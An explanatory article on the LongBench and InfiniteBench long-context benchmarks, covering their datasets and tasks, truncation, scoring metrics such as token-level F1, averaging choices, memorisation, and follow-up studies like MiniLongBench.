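# LongBench and InfiniteBench: what their tasks measure, how length groups change comparisons, and where token-level F1 fails

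## How a long-context benchmark produces a score

LongBench and InfiniteBench are benchmarks for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A benchmark is a collection of test questions with fixed scoring rules. Most of the questions in these two come with a long text, such as a government report, a set of Wikipedia articles or a whole novel, and the model is supposed to need that text to answer. Researchers run a model on the questions, score the answers with a program and publish an average.

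A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. *Stacked from One* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the term as the largest number of tokens on which a model can "behave normally". In practice these two limits can differ, because a model may accept a long text without error and still fail to use what is in it.

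A model can accept a very long input and still score close to zero on it. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the windows of leading models at about a million tokens. Its experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model with a training length of 32,000 tokens, and extended its window with YaRN, a common technique that changes how a model encodes token positions. The researchers tested the extended model on RULER, a benchmark of artificial tasks that can be generated at any length, and compared it with the same base model using their proposed method. Both versions accepted inputs of a million tokens, but at that length the YaRN version scored 1.6 out of 100 and the other scored 60.5.

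### Where the two suites came from

Before 2023, researchers often judged long-text models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token (lower is better). Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) objected in *LongBench* that perplexity may not reflect performance on real tasks. A model can often guess the next word from the last few sentences, even if it has understood little of the previous hundred pages. A much later result supports this objection. Han and colleagues built a system that compresses a long text before the model answers. When they switched the compression off, perplexity improved, but the score on questions about several documents fell.

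The other common test was retrieval, in which a model must find a short item, such as a five-digit pass key, hidden in a mass of irrelevant text. Bai and colleagues doubted that such artificial tasks reflect real use, and later evidence again supports them. *From 128K to 4M* (Xu, Ping and colleagues, 2025) compared two relatives of Meta's Llama 3 model. Gradient, which has a window of a million tokens, passed the hidden-number test up to that length, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made errors even within its own 128,000-token window. But on LV-Eval, a question-answering benchmark, Llama 3.1 scored 26.55 and Gradient 14.14 on inputs of under 128,000 tokens.

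Researchers at Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences released LongBench in August 2023. It contains 4,750 test items from 21 datasets in English, Chinese and program code. The English items average 6,711 words, which was long for the models of the time.

Within months, several companies were advertising windows of 100,000 tokens or more, while existing benchmarks averaged around 10,000. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), another group at Tsinghua, set out to close that gap with *∞BENCH*, usually written InfiniteBench. Released in February 2024, it has 3,946 items in 12 tasks, with an average length of about 200,000 tokens. The group also made shorter versions of some of the computer-generated tasks. They tested four models whose makers had presented them as able to handle such lengths, and the models generally did worse as the input grew.

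### One question, from document to average

LongBench (Bai et al.) describes every test item as three pieces of text: an input *I*, a context *C* and an answer *A*. The model receives *I* and *C* and must produce *A*. Usually *I* and *A* are short and *C* is long. The format also covers tasks without a question, such as some summarisation tasks where *I* is empty, and tasks where *C* holds worked examples instead of a document.

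Suppose *C* is a 60,000-token audit of a city's flood defences and *I* is the question "Which body took over the pumping stations in 2019?" The stored reference *A*, called the gold answer, is "Regional Water Board". The scoring program compares the model's output only with the gold answer.

Whoever chooses the document and writes the question has to consider how a program will score the answer. For one of their new datasets, Bai and colleagues had three PhD students write questions about legal documents, government reports, academic papers and similar texts. The guidelines called for definite, fairly short answers, which a program can check most easily, and for evidence scattered through the document. Question writers also have to consider what the model may already know. No model could have memorised the invented audit, but it may well know a Wikipedia article or a famous novel. On a dataset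 built from Wikipedia, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, then a leading commercial model, scored 51.6 with the documents and still scored 31.7 without them.

Next, the evaluator decides what to ask for and where to put the instruction, then combines the question and document into a prompt, the full text that goes to the model. LongBench's templates mostly state the instruction both before and after the document, and for questions like this one they ask for only the answer. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts for each combination of model and task and tuned them on short dummy examples, so the models in their comparison did not all receive the same wording.

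With the audit included, the prompt is now a little over 60,000 tokens long, so it has to be shortened for a model with a 32,000-token window. Both suites use middle truncation, which removes the middle of the input and joins the two ends, because instructions and questions usually come at the start or end. Here it keeps the first 16,000 tokens and the last 16,000. The model can still find the sentence about the Water Board if it is 10,000 tokens in, but not if it is 30,000 tokens in, and then a wrong answer is no evidence about how well the model reads. A model with a 128,000-token window would have received the whole audit, so two scores in the same table can be based on different texts. Han and colleagues point out that truncation also makes some tasks easier, since the relevant passage is often near one of the ends.

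Before the model writes its answer, the evaluator must decide how it will pick each token and when it must stop. LongBench used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so that others can reproduce the output. It capped answers at between 32 and 512 tokens, depending on the dataset. InfiniteBench kept each model's default settings. For the one open model in its comparison, it lists caps from 3 to 30,000 tokens, with 40 for questions about novels. Under a tight cap, a model that begins by restating the question may run out of room before it gives the answer.

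Say the model gets there in time and writes "It was the Regional Water Board." A program now compares this with the gold answer, and the decision is which rule it follows. Three kinds of rule matter most:

- Exact match gives 1 if the output equals the gold answer, after any normalisation such as removing capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise.
- Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right, and it suits tasks where the answer is a label, a number or the letter of an option.
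- Overlap scores give partial credit for words that the output shares with the gold answer; token-level F1 counts the shared words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

In "token-level F1", a token is a whole word rather than a piece of one. LongBench scores its code tasks by edit similarity, which reflects how many characters must change to turn the output into the reference.

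A human reader would give the answer about the Water Board full marks. Exact match gives it no credit because of the extra words, and token-level F1 gives it partial credit. The wrong answer "Regional Electricity Board" would also earn partial credit under F1, for the two words it shares with the gold answer. Bai and colleagues, who built LongBench, warned that overlap scores may underrate models that tend to write longer responses. Zhang and colleagues, who built InfiniteBench, warned that exact-match scores depend on the prompt and on how the program extracts the answer from the output.

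Finally, the benchmark averages the flood question's score with those of the other questions in its dataset. This mean, usually on a scale of 0 to 100, is the dataset's score. LongBench then averages the dataset scores within each of six categories and takes the mean of the six results. Each category counts equally in this macro-average, however many datasets or questions it has. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 44.7 in 2023, with category scores ranging from 23.9 for summarisation to 57.6 for tasks with worked examples.

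The choice of average can matter as much as a real difference between models. LongBench's overall score is a macro-average that gives each task category equal weight. By this measure, two open models of 2023, LongChat and Vicuna, scored 31.6 and 30.5. A plain mean over the 21 datasets cuts LongChat's lead from 1.1 points to 0.2, because much of that lead comes from the synthetic tasks, a category of only three datasets. InfiniteBench uses the plain mean of its task scores, so each of its 50 long-arithmetic problems has almost twelve times the weight of each of its 590 pass-key questions. *RefineKV* (2026) follows LongBench's official prompts, output limits and scoring rules on 16 of the datasets, but uses "macro-average" to mean the plain mean over tasks. Bai and colleagues advised against judging models by a simple average over all tasks, since the tasks with the widest spread of scores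 may decide the ranking, and recommended assessing each category separately.

### What researchers use the scores for now

Researchers still report results on both suites, but their use of these benchmarks has changed since 2023. Recent papers mostly change how a single model handles long inputs, then use the scores to see what got better or worse.

Some of these changes extend the context window. In April 2025, Xu and colleagues extended the window of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 128,000 tokens to one, two and four million. The InfiniteBench average rose from 24.66 to between 30.38 and 32.49. The four-million version scored lowest of the three, so a longer window did not by itself raise the score. They did not report LongBench scores. In March 2026, Han and colleagues tested their own method of extending short-window models on only 14 LongBench tasks and three InfiniteBench tasks. With Llama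 2 as the base, their method raised the score for finding a hidden number from 1.85 to 82.79, but the score for questions over several documents rose only from 22.60 to 30.93.

Other work tries to reduce the memory and computation that long inputs require. A model computes numbers called keys and values for every token it reads, and stores them so that it doesn't have to reread the text for each new word it writes. This KV cache grows in proportion to the input's length. Wesch, Liu and Niehues (2026), in *KV²*, cite an estimate of roughly 320 gigabytes for a million tokens in a model with 70 billion parameters. Their method discards most of the cache and tries to keep the important entries. With 5% of the cache left, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 39.91 on LongBench, compared with 49.33 with the full cache and 29.12 with the best competing method. They ran InfiniteBench on a single sample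 of 10% of the items, so small differences there are hard to trust. A related approach keeps the whole cache but uses only part of it at each step. *Sparse Attention Is Matrix Approximation, Not Choosing from a Bag of Values* (2026) tests a new rule for choosing that part, with two existing methods on InfiniteBench and a third on LongBench.

These benchmarks are better suited to comparing two versions of a model than to ranking unrelated models. If both versions receive the same prompt, output limit and scoring rule, the difference between their scores depends less on those choices than either score does. It still depends on what the items require. In experiments by Wesch and colleagues, a competing method that kept only 2% of the cache scored 91.34 on TriviaQA, one of LongBench's datasets, compared with 91.64 for the full cache. On a task of matching a summary to its source paragraph, the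 same method's score fell from 99.50 to 25.50. The likely reason is that the long part of a TriviaQA item consists of worked examples, while the passage to read comes with the question. A model can therefore lose nearly all of the long context and score almost as well, but the LongBench average still counts TriviaQA as a long-context task.

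## The 21 datasets of LongBench

TriviaQA is one of the 21 datasets in LongBench, which differ widely in how much of the long text is needed to answer. Bai and colleagues took six datasets from earlier research with little change, adapted ten others and made five themselves. Fourteen are in English, five are in Chinese and two contain program code. Most have 200 items, but the English version of MultiFieldQA has 150 and the two code datasets have 500 each.

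The table gives average lengths in words for English and code, and in characters for Chinese. THUDM, the Tsinghua group that hosts the data, uses these units because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. "F1" means token-level F1.

| Category | Dataset | Long text | Average length | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-document questions | NarrativeQA | novel or film script | 18,409 | F1 |
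| | Qasper | research paper | 3,619 | F1 |
| | MultiFieldQA-en | report, paper or article | 4,559 | F1 |
| | MultiFieldQA-zh (Chinese) | report, judgment or article | 6,701 | F1 |
| Multi-document questions | HotpotQA | Wikipedia articles | 9,151 | F1 |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | Wikipedia articles | 4,887 | F1 |
| | MuSiQue | Wikipedia articles | 11,214 | F1 |
| | DuReader (Chinese) | 20 web documents | 15,768 | ROUGE-L |
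| Summarisation | GovReport | government report | 8,734 | ROUGE-L |
| | QMSum | meeting transcript | 10,614 | ROUGE-L |
| | MultiNews | 2 to 10 news articles | 2,113 | ROUGE-L |
| | VCSUM (Chinese) | meeting transcript | 15,380 | ROUGE-L |
| Few-shot learning | TREC | 100 to 600 labelled questions | 5,177 | accuracy |
| | TriviaQA | 2 to 24 solved reading exercises | 8,209 | F1 |
| | SAMSum | 10 to 100 summarised chats | 6,258 | ROUGE-L |
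| | LSHT (Chinese) | 10 to 40 labelled news items | 22,337 | accuracy |
| Synthetic tasks | PassageCount | Wikipedia passages with repeats | 11,141 | exact match |
| | PassageRetrieval-en | 30 Wikipedia passages | 9,289 | exact match |
| | PassageRetrieval-zh (Chinese) | 30 web passages | 6,745 | exact match |
| Code completion | LCC | one code file | 1,235 | edit similarity |
| | RepoBench-P | snippets from several files | 4,206 | edit similarity |

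### Questions about one document or several

In the single-document category, the model reads one text and gives a short answer. NarrativeQA has questions about the plots and characters of novels and film scripts. Qasper has questions about research papers on natural language processing. Practitioners in that field wrote its questions and answers, and the prompt allows "yes", "no" and "unanswerable" as replies.

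Bai and colleagues made the two MultiFieldQA datasets to cover a wider range of subjects. PhD students wrote one question for each document, following guidelines that called for short answers, scattered evidence and varied questions. Some questions ask for a single fact such as a date, others ask whom the document is mainly about, and others require several steps of reasoning. Each item took about five minutes. When the students checked one another's answers, they found no mistakes.

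The average English document takes 18 minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute, so in five minutes the annotators probably skimmed. That would favour questions about one passage over questions about the whole document. The perfect agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because people rarely disagree about a date or a name.

Multi-document questions require the model to combine facts from different texts. *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the debt-to-GDP ratio of the country where Anthony Ukpo served in government. One passage identifies Ukpo as a former minister in Nigeria, and another puts Nigeria's ratio at 11 percent. Each such step is called a hop. HotpotQA has two-hop questions, which people wrote after reading two related paragraphs. 2WikiMultihopQA uses templates to generate questions with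 up to five hops. MuSiQue joins simple questions into chains of up to four hops, which annotators then reworded to read naturally.

These three datasets were originally much shorter. Each question came with two to four paragraphs of evidence and several irrelevant ones, known as distractors. Bai and colleagues replaced the evidence paragraphs with the complete Wikipedia articles that contain them, added the articles containing the distractors until the text reached a maximum length, and then shuffled the articles so that the evidence could be anywhere. A HotpotQA item now averages 9,151 words, but its answer still depends on the same two paragraphs, so the added text makes the evidence harder to find without adding reasoning steps.

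DuReader, the Chinese dataset in this category, uses questions from Baidu's search and question-answering services. Each question comes with several relevant documents, and Bai and colleagues added arbitrary documents from the dataset's million or so until each question had 20. Most of the added documents are probably irrelevant, so they should be fairly easy for a model to ignore.

### Summaries, worked examples, puzzles and code

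The four summarisation datasets come closest to ordinary reading of a whole text. GovReport asks for a one-page summary of a report from the US Government Accountability Office or the Congressional Research Service. MultiNews asks for one summary of several articles about the same event. QMSum is narrower and asks the model to answer a query about a meeting transcript in one or more sentences. VCSUM uses long segments of Chinese meetings. The metric for all four is ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

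In few-shot learning, the long text is a series of solved examples, and the model must solve one more. A script picks the number of examples at random for each item, within the ranges in the table. In TREC, the model sorts a question into one of 50 types, and in LSHT it sorts a Chinese news story into one of 24 classes. Neither prompt lists the labels, so the model has to learn them from the examples. TriviaQA and SAMSum depend less on the examples, since a capable model can already answer a question about a passage or summarise a chat.

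Two of the three synthetic tasks test whether a model can find a passage from a description. The model receives 30 passages and a summary of one of them, written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and must give the number of the summarised passage. The third task, PassageCount, is meant to force the model to use the entire text. The model must count the different passages in a shuffled set where some are repeated.

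To generate a PassageCount item, a script draws a total *M* between 17 and 50, then a number *N* between 2 and *M*. It takes *N* different passages from Wikipedia and samples from them *M* times with replacement, so some of the *N* passages may never appear. If *M* and *N* are both 30, only about 19 different passages appear on average. The gold answer is therefore reliable only if the script counts the different passages after sampling instead of storing *N*.

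For code completion, the model writes the next line of a program. LCC supplies the earlier lines of a single file. RepoBench-P adds snippets from other files in the same project, including the one that annotators judged most useful. In each RepoBench-P item, the current file has not yet used the module it needs, so the model has to look in the other files. The scoring program measures the edit similarity between the first non-comment line of the output and the real next line.

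### Which categories move the overall score

Each of the six categories counts for one-sixth of the macro-average, so readers can trace a gap between two models to the categories. In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 44.7 and Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k scored 30.5.

| Category | GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k | Difference | Share of the overall gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-document questions | 45.1 | 31.8 | 13.3 | 2.2 |
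| Multi-document questions | 36.2 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 2.9 |
| Summarisation | 23.9 | 23.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Few-shot learning | 57.6 | 56.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Synthetic tasks | 51.0 | 5.3 | 45.7 | 7.6 |
| Code completion | 54.1 | 47.3 | 6.8 | 1.1 |

The six category differences add up to 84.7, so their average, the gap between the models before rounding, is 14.1 points. Synthetic tasks account for 54% of that gap and summarisation for less than 1%. Without the synthetic category, the two scores would be 43.4 and 35.6, a gap of 7.8 points.

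Passage retrieval accounts for all of GPT-3.5's advantage on synthetic tasks. GPT-3.5 scored 71.0 in English and 77.5 in Chinese, while Vicuna scored 4.5 and 5.0. A random guess among 30 passages would be right 3.3% of the time, so Vicuna was barely above chance. Vicuna scored slightly higher on PassageCount, 6.5 to 4.5. More than half of GPT-3.5's overall lead therefore comes from 400 passage-retrieval items out of 4,750.

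Bai and colleagues noticed this pattern. They suggested that ROUGE-L and edit similarity are not sensitive enough to separate strong models from weak ones, which would explain why summarisation and code scores bunch together. On synthetic tasks, models tended to do either very well or very badly. Bai and colleagues therefore warned that a few tasks can dominate a simple average, but the warning applies equally to their own overall score, the macro-average. The synthetic tasks would supply 49% of the gap between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna in a plain mean over the 21 datasets, slightly less than they do in the macro-average. Researchers still report it. *SEER* (2026), which tests a way of compressing long text into images, uses all 21 datasets and gives the macro-average as its overall score.

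Bai and colleagues also checked how similarly the datasets rank models. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. Most datasets within a category correlated strongly, and correlations were higher between datasets in the same language. Qasper and RepoBench-P had lower correlations, and PassageCount correlated with almost no other dataset because every model was close to guessing. Bai and colleagues took the variety as a sign that the suite covers different abilities. That is plausible, but they tested only eight models, and with so few, a change of one or two places can move a correlation a lot.

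A low overall score on LongBench can come from weak Chinese as well as from trouble with long texts. Llama2-7B-chat-4k, an earlier model from Meta, scored 31.0 on the English tasks and 14.3 on the Chinese ones (both averages include code). On VCSUM it scored 0.2. ChatGLM2-6B-32k, from Tsinghua and Zhipu AI, scored 40.9 on the English tasks and 41.7 on the Chinese ones.

A model's score can also change when another team reruns the benchmark. The documentation of LOOM-Scope, a software package for running long-context benchmarks, reports 24.9 for ChatGLM2-6B, while the original paper reports 25.7. The few-shot score differs most, at 38.2 in the documentation and 41.3 in the paper. A one-point gap between models tested by different teams is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

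### How well models answer without the text

Bai and colleagues avoided the training sets of the older datasets, except for VCSUM, to reduce the risk that a model answers from memory. This excludes some question-and-answer pairs that models have probably seen, but not Wikipedia, which nearly every language model trains on. So they also tested three models on the questions without the context and compared the scores with those the models got when given both.

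| Dataset | GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, without → with text | Llama2-7B-chat-4k, without → with text | ChatGLM2-6B-32k, without → with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31.7 → 51.6 | 25.5 → 25.4 | 17.0 → 45.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.9 → 37.7 | 28.2 → 32.8 | 19.9 → 34.0 |
| MuSiQue | 15.0 → 26.9 | 9.8 → 9.4 | 7.7 → 21.9 |
| MultiFieldQA-en | 15.7 → 52.3 | 16.4 → 36.8 | 12.5 → 46.2 |

Llama2-7B did no better on HotpotQA with the articles than without them, so its score of 25.4 is not evidence that it used them. On the English half of MultiFieldQA, by contrast, Llama2-7B gained 20.4 points from the documents and GPT-3.5 gained 36.6. On the Chinese half, GPT-3.5 rose from 10.9 to 61.2. Annotators wrote the MultiFieldQA questions specially for LongBench, about less familiar documents, so a model has little chance of answering them from memory.

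LongBench proposes measuring long-context ability by the difference between a model's scores with and without the text. This can change which model looks better. On HotpotQA with the text, GPT-3.5 beat ChatGLM2-6B-32k by 51.6 to 45.1, but the text raised ChatGLM2's score by 28.1 points and GPT-3.5's by only 19.9. ChatGLM2 also gained more on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

The difference score is biased against models that already know many of the answers, because reading the text can't improve an answer that is already correct. Dividing each gain by the points still available corrects for some of this. On HotpotQA, ChatGLM2 then gets 34% of the available points and GPT-3.5 gets 29%, so the order is still reversed. The score without text also includes lucky guesses, for example on Qasper's yes-or-no questions, and partial credit for stray shared words, so it doesn't measure memory alone.

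Newer models can answer more of the questions without the text. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, questions from several of these datasets without any text, to filter out those it answered correctly by exact match. This left 47% of the questions in HotpotQA, 51% in 2WikiMultihopQA, 70% in MuSiQue, 81% in MultiFieldQA, 86% in NarrativeQA and 99% in Qasper. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also tested GPT-4o without the text and found that it answered 41% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with the 53% implied by Li and colleagues' filter. Both studies found that, of the three Wikipedia datasets, HotpotQA was the easiest to answer from memory and MuSiQue the hardest.

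Fang and colleagues call their metric exact match, but it must be looser than that. An output that exactly matches the gold answer also has an F1 of 1, so average exact match cannot be higher than average F1, yet in their results it often is. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4 scores 0.63 on exact match and 0.23 on F1 for 2WikiMultihopQA.

Fang and colleagues also tried to repair the datasets. Their program flags items as leaked, rewrites the key evidence to contradict what models learned in training, and changes the correct answers to fit. GPT-4o's score on HotpotQA fell from 0.69 to 0.45 after this treatment. They attribute such drops to memorisation, which is surely part of the explanation. But their test for leakage also flags any question that a model gets wrong after a rewording, whatever the reason. It flagged 77% of the English MultiFieldQA items and 71% of the HotpotQA items, although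 models do far worse on MultiFieldQA than on HotpotQA when they aren't given the text. The rewritten evidence may also contradict facts elsewhere in the articles, which would make an item harder even for a model that hadn't memorised it.

Memorisation matters in current research that uses these datasets. *TopoCompress* (2026) tests a method of shortening long inputs, with models that include GPT-5-mini, on five LongBench datasets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, Qasper and MultiFieldQA. If the method deletes evidence that the model already knows, the model can still answer and the loss will not show in the score. This risk is lower with Qasper and MultiFieldQA than with the other three.

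### How much of the text a model needs

Bai and colleagues also tested whether models could answer questions from a few excerpts instead of the full text. They cut each document into chunks and used a retrieval program to find those most similar to the question. The model received either the top seven chunks of 200 words or the top three of 500, about 1,400 to 1,500 words in all (characters for Chinese). Of the three retrieval programs they compared on the eight question-answering datasets, the best was an OpenAI system that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, was clearly the worst.

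With the best retrieval setting, GPT-3.5's average fell only from 40.7 to 39.9 and ChatGLM2-6B-32k's from 36.1 to 34.4. Llama2-7B, which had the shortest window, improved from 19.9 to 24.0 but was still far behind the other two. Bai and colleagues concluded that retrieval can partly make up for a model's weakness with long texts but cannot replace the ability to read them.

The results also indicate that the main difficulty in most of these questions is finding a few relevant paragraphs among many. GPT-3.5 kept 98% of its score with a small fraction of the text. When it was given seven chunks instead of the full text, its score rose from 37.7 to 44.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and it also improved on MuSiQue. A high score shows that a model, or a search program used with it, can find the relevant paragraphs, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can follow an argument across 10,000 words.

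Retrieval also changes how to interpret Llama2-7B's result on HotpotQA. The articles had added nothing to its score, but it reached 34.7 with the best seven chunks, so it could use the evidence when it received it. In the full test, 9,000 words did not fit into a window of 4,000 tokens, so middle truncation removed much of each item and left mostly distractors.

The result was different when the models summarised each chunk separately and then worked from the joined summaries. GPT-3.5's average fell from 23.9 to 18.0 and Llama2-7B's from 18.5 to 8.6. Scores improved only on VCSUM. Some of the loss may come from the metric, since a summary of summaries moves further from the original wording and ROUGE-L measures shared wording. The drop still suggests that a few well-chosen extracts cannot replace the full text when the task concerns all of it.

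Li and colleagues reviewed later studies and found that some found retrieval better while others got better results from giving the model the full text, a disagreement they attribute partly to differences in models and datasets. They then tested GPT-4o on 13,628 questions from 12 datasets, after removing those it could answer without any text. It answered 56.3% correctly with the full text and 49.0% with the best of five retrieval systems. The full text's advantage was large on HotpotQA (876 correct answers against 723) and small on Qasper (884 against 863). They caution that padding an item with distractors partly imitates retrieval and may put retrieval at an unfair disadvantage. GPT-4o needed retrieval to answer nearly a tenth of the questions correctly, so even a strong model sometimes missed evidence in a full text that it could use in an extract.

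### What MiniLongBench keeps with 5% of the items

A benchmark needs fewer items if many of them test the same thing. In *MiniLongBench*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025) cut LongBench from 4,750 items to 237, which reduces the computation to 4.5% of the original. They wanted a shorter test because a full run took some models 15 to 30 hours on eight consumer graphics cards, and researchers developing a model may want to repeat the test many times.

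Their method borrows from the theory behind school examinations, where statisticians estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of results. Huang and colleagues first turned the text of every item into a list of ten numbers. They then adjusted these numbers using the results of 20 language models, so that items which the same models tend to get right or wrong ended up close together. The formula for the probability that model *i* succeeds on item *j* is

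1 / (1 + exp(−*e*ⱼ·*θ*ᵢ + *β*ⱼ)),

where *θ*ᵢ describes the model's abilities, *e*ⱼ describes the abilities that the item requires and *β*ⱼ is its difficulty. The formula needs a pass or a fail, so they converted scores such as F1 by means of a cut-off. Finally, they sorted the items into 237 clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a test item.

There are two ways to score a new model. Averaging its results on the 237 items gives a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the full benchmark. Using those results to estimate *θ*, and then using the formula to predict the score on all 4,750 items, raises the correlation to 0.97. The two scores can differ widely. On synthetic tasks, DeepSeek-V3 gets 0.67 when scored directly and 0.26 by prediction. Huang and colleagues accept this because they care about rankings, but it means that MiniLongBench scores should not be compared with LongBench scores.

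They see the high correlations as proof that LongBench is highly redundant. To test this further, they deleted 95% to 99% of the items at random, 10,000 times, and many of the remaining subsets still ranked models much as the full suite does. However, they analyzed only the 7,500 subsets with the highest correlations, which makes random deletion look more reliable than it is. They do say that the results of random deletion vary too much for practical use.

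The questions are redundant only for ranking very different models. Huang and colleagues' collection of more than 60 models ranges from 135 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3, and from context windows of 2,000 tokens to 128,000. Almost any reasonable selection of questions would put most of these in the right order. Researchers now mostly use LongBench to compare two versions of one model, which are much harder to tell apart. MiniLongBench has six items from NarrativeQA and four from PassageCount, so a single answer can change the score by 17 points on NarrativeQA and 25 on PassageCount. They name summarisation and synthetic tasks as the areas that most need improvement.

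Their direct scores also show that the synthetic category, which separated GPT-3.5 from Vicuna more than any other category did in 2023, can no longer distinguish between some newer models. Six models, from the small Qwen2.5-7B to DeepSeek-V3, have the same synthetic score of 0.67. All six are perfect on both passage retrieval tasks and get none of the four PassageCount items right.

Code completion now has an outsized effect instead. Qwen2.5-14B scores 0.01 there, while the original Llama-7B, a much weaker model, scores 0.57. Qwen can write code, so the likely cause is the form of its answers. If a model begins with an explanation, the scoring program compares that explanation with the expected line of code. This category lowers Qwen2.5-14B's overall score to 0.42, just below GPT-3.5-Turbo's 0.45. Averaged over the other five categories, Qwen leads 0.50 to 0.42.

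## The 12 tasks of InfiniteBench

A handful of items can decide a comparison on LongBench, and the risk is at least as great on InfiniteBench, which has only 12 tasks and averages them directly. Zhang and colleagues adapted two of the tasks, Retrieve.PassKey and Retrieve.KV, from earlier research. They created the other ten, five by program and five by hand. "En." and "Zh." in task names stand for English and Chinese. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

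| Task | Long text | Items | Input | Answer | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve.PassKey | filler with a hidden number | 590 | 122,400 | 2 | accuracy |
| Retrieve.Number | filler with a longer hidden number | 590 | 122,400 | 4 | accuracy |
| Retrieve.KV | list of paired random codes | 500 | 121,100 | 22.7 | accuracy |
| En.Sum | novel | 103 | 103,500 | 1,100 | ROUGE-L-Sum |
| En.QA | novel | 351 | 192,600 | 4.8 | F1 (discussed below) |
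| En.MC | novel | 229 | 184,400 | 5.3 | accuracy |
| Zh.QA | Chinese novel | 189 | 2,068,600 | 6.3 | F1 (discussed below) |
| En.Dia | film and drama scripts | 200 | 103,600 | 3.4 | accuracy |
| Code.Debug | software project | 394 | 114,700 | 4.8 | accuracy |
| Code.Run | many small functions | 400 | 75,200 | 1.3 | accuracy |
| Math.Calc | one long sum | 50 | 43,900 | 43,900 | correct values before the first error |
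| Math.Find | list of numbers | 350 | 87,900 | 1.3 | accuracy |

The items in InfiniteBench average about 200,000 tokens, or about 121,000 without the Zh.QA task. Zh.QA has under 5% of the items but 46% of all the text, because its novels average more than two million tokens. Three of the tasks are shorter than 100,000 tokens.

Some of these figures are uncertain. The project's official README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 175 items for Zh.QA and an average of 171,500 tokens for En.Sum. The paper's count for Zh.QA is probably right for the original release, since the paper's 12 counts add up to its stated total of 3,946. The README's figure for En.Sum is more plausible, because *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that reuses three of the novel tasks, gives a typical length of 154,000 tokens for it.

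### Tasks that depend on one part of the text

Retrieve.PassKey tests whether a model can find a number hidden in filler text, in a sentence such as "The pass key is 40317". The sentence appears at 59 evenly spaced positions across the items, with ten different keys at each position.

Retrieve.Number hides a ten-digit number that contains runs of the same digit, such as 3355500078. A model that finds the right place but leaves out one zero gets no credit. Zhang and colleagues added this task because models in their early trials had trouble with repeated digits.

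The text in Retrieve.KV is a list of thousands of random codes, paired as keys and values. The model receives one key and must copy out its value. This is harder than finding a pass key because the right pair looks like all the others, while a sentence about a pass key stands out from the filler. YaRN-Mistral, an open model with an extended window, scored 92.71 on Retrieve.PassKey and 0 on Retrieve.KV.

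Code.Debug also mostly tests whether a model can find the right place in the input. Zhang and colleagues took Python projects of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens from PyPI, a public collection of software packages, and joined each project's files into one. Three of them then inserted an obvious error into one function, such as an unclosed bracket, an infinite loop or a missing variable. At first the model had to name the faulty function without any options to choose from, but none of the models they tried could find even an unclosed bracket, so they made the task multiple choice with four options.

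The options make the task depend much less on reading a long context. A search program could find the four functions and show the model only those. That would be enough to spot an unclosed bracket, but not always a call with the wrong number of arguments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval would easily solve many of the items, and ask users not to use it.

En.Dia uses film and drama scripts. A program replaces one occurrence of a speaker's name with a mask, and the model has to work out who is speaking. If a judge says "Sit down, Mr Doyle" and the masked speaker replies "I will not, your honour," the missing name should be Doyle. The best clues are often in the neighbouring lines, as here, but sometimes the model would need to know the characters from earlier scenes. Scripts under 100,000 tokens are padded with other scripts. The average item is only 103,600 tokens long, so most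 items probably contain padding.

### Tasks that depend on many parts

Code.Run asks for the result of a chain of small functions, which are scattered among many others. For example:

- func_1(x) returns func_8(x) − 6
- func_8(x) returns func_3(x) + 10
- func_3(x) returns x + 2

To find func_1(3), the model has to follow the calls down to func_3, which returns 5, and then work back up through 15 to 9. Zhang and colleagues call the number of successive calls the depth, which is 2 here and goes up to 10 in the benchmark. They say the task tests keeping track of a state. But each function calls at most one other, so even the deepest item depends on only 11 functions, and the rest are distractors.

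Math.Find does require the whole text. The model receives a long list of numbers and must give one of the three largest, one of the three smallest or the median. In the list 14, 3, 88, 41, 27, 60, 9, the second largest is 60 and the median is 27. Any number the model skips could be the answer. The median is harder to find than the largest number, because a reader can find the largest by remembering one candidate at a time, while the median depends on how all the numbers rank.

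In Math.Calc, the text is a single sum with thousands of additions and subtractions. The model has to write the running total after every step, because models could not produce the final answer directly. For 12 + 5 − 9 + 4, the correct output is 12, 17, 8, 12. A model that writes 12, 17, 9, 13 gets credit for only the first two values. An early mistake therefore loses almost all the credit for an item, even if every later step is correct. GPT-4 scored 0.01 out of 100, so it must usually have made a mistake within the first few values.

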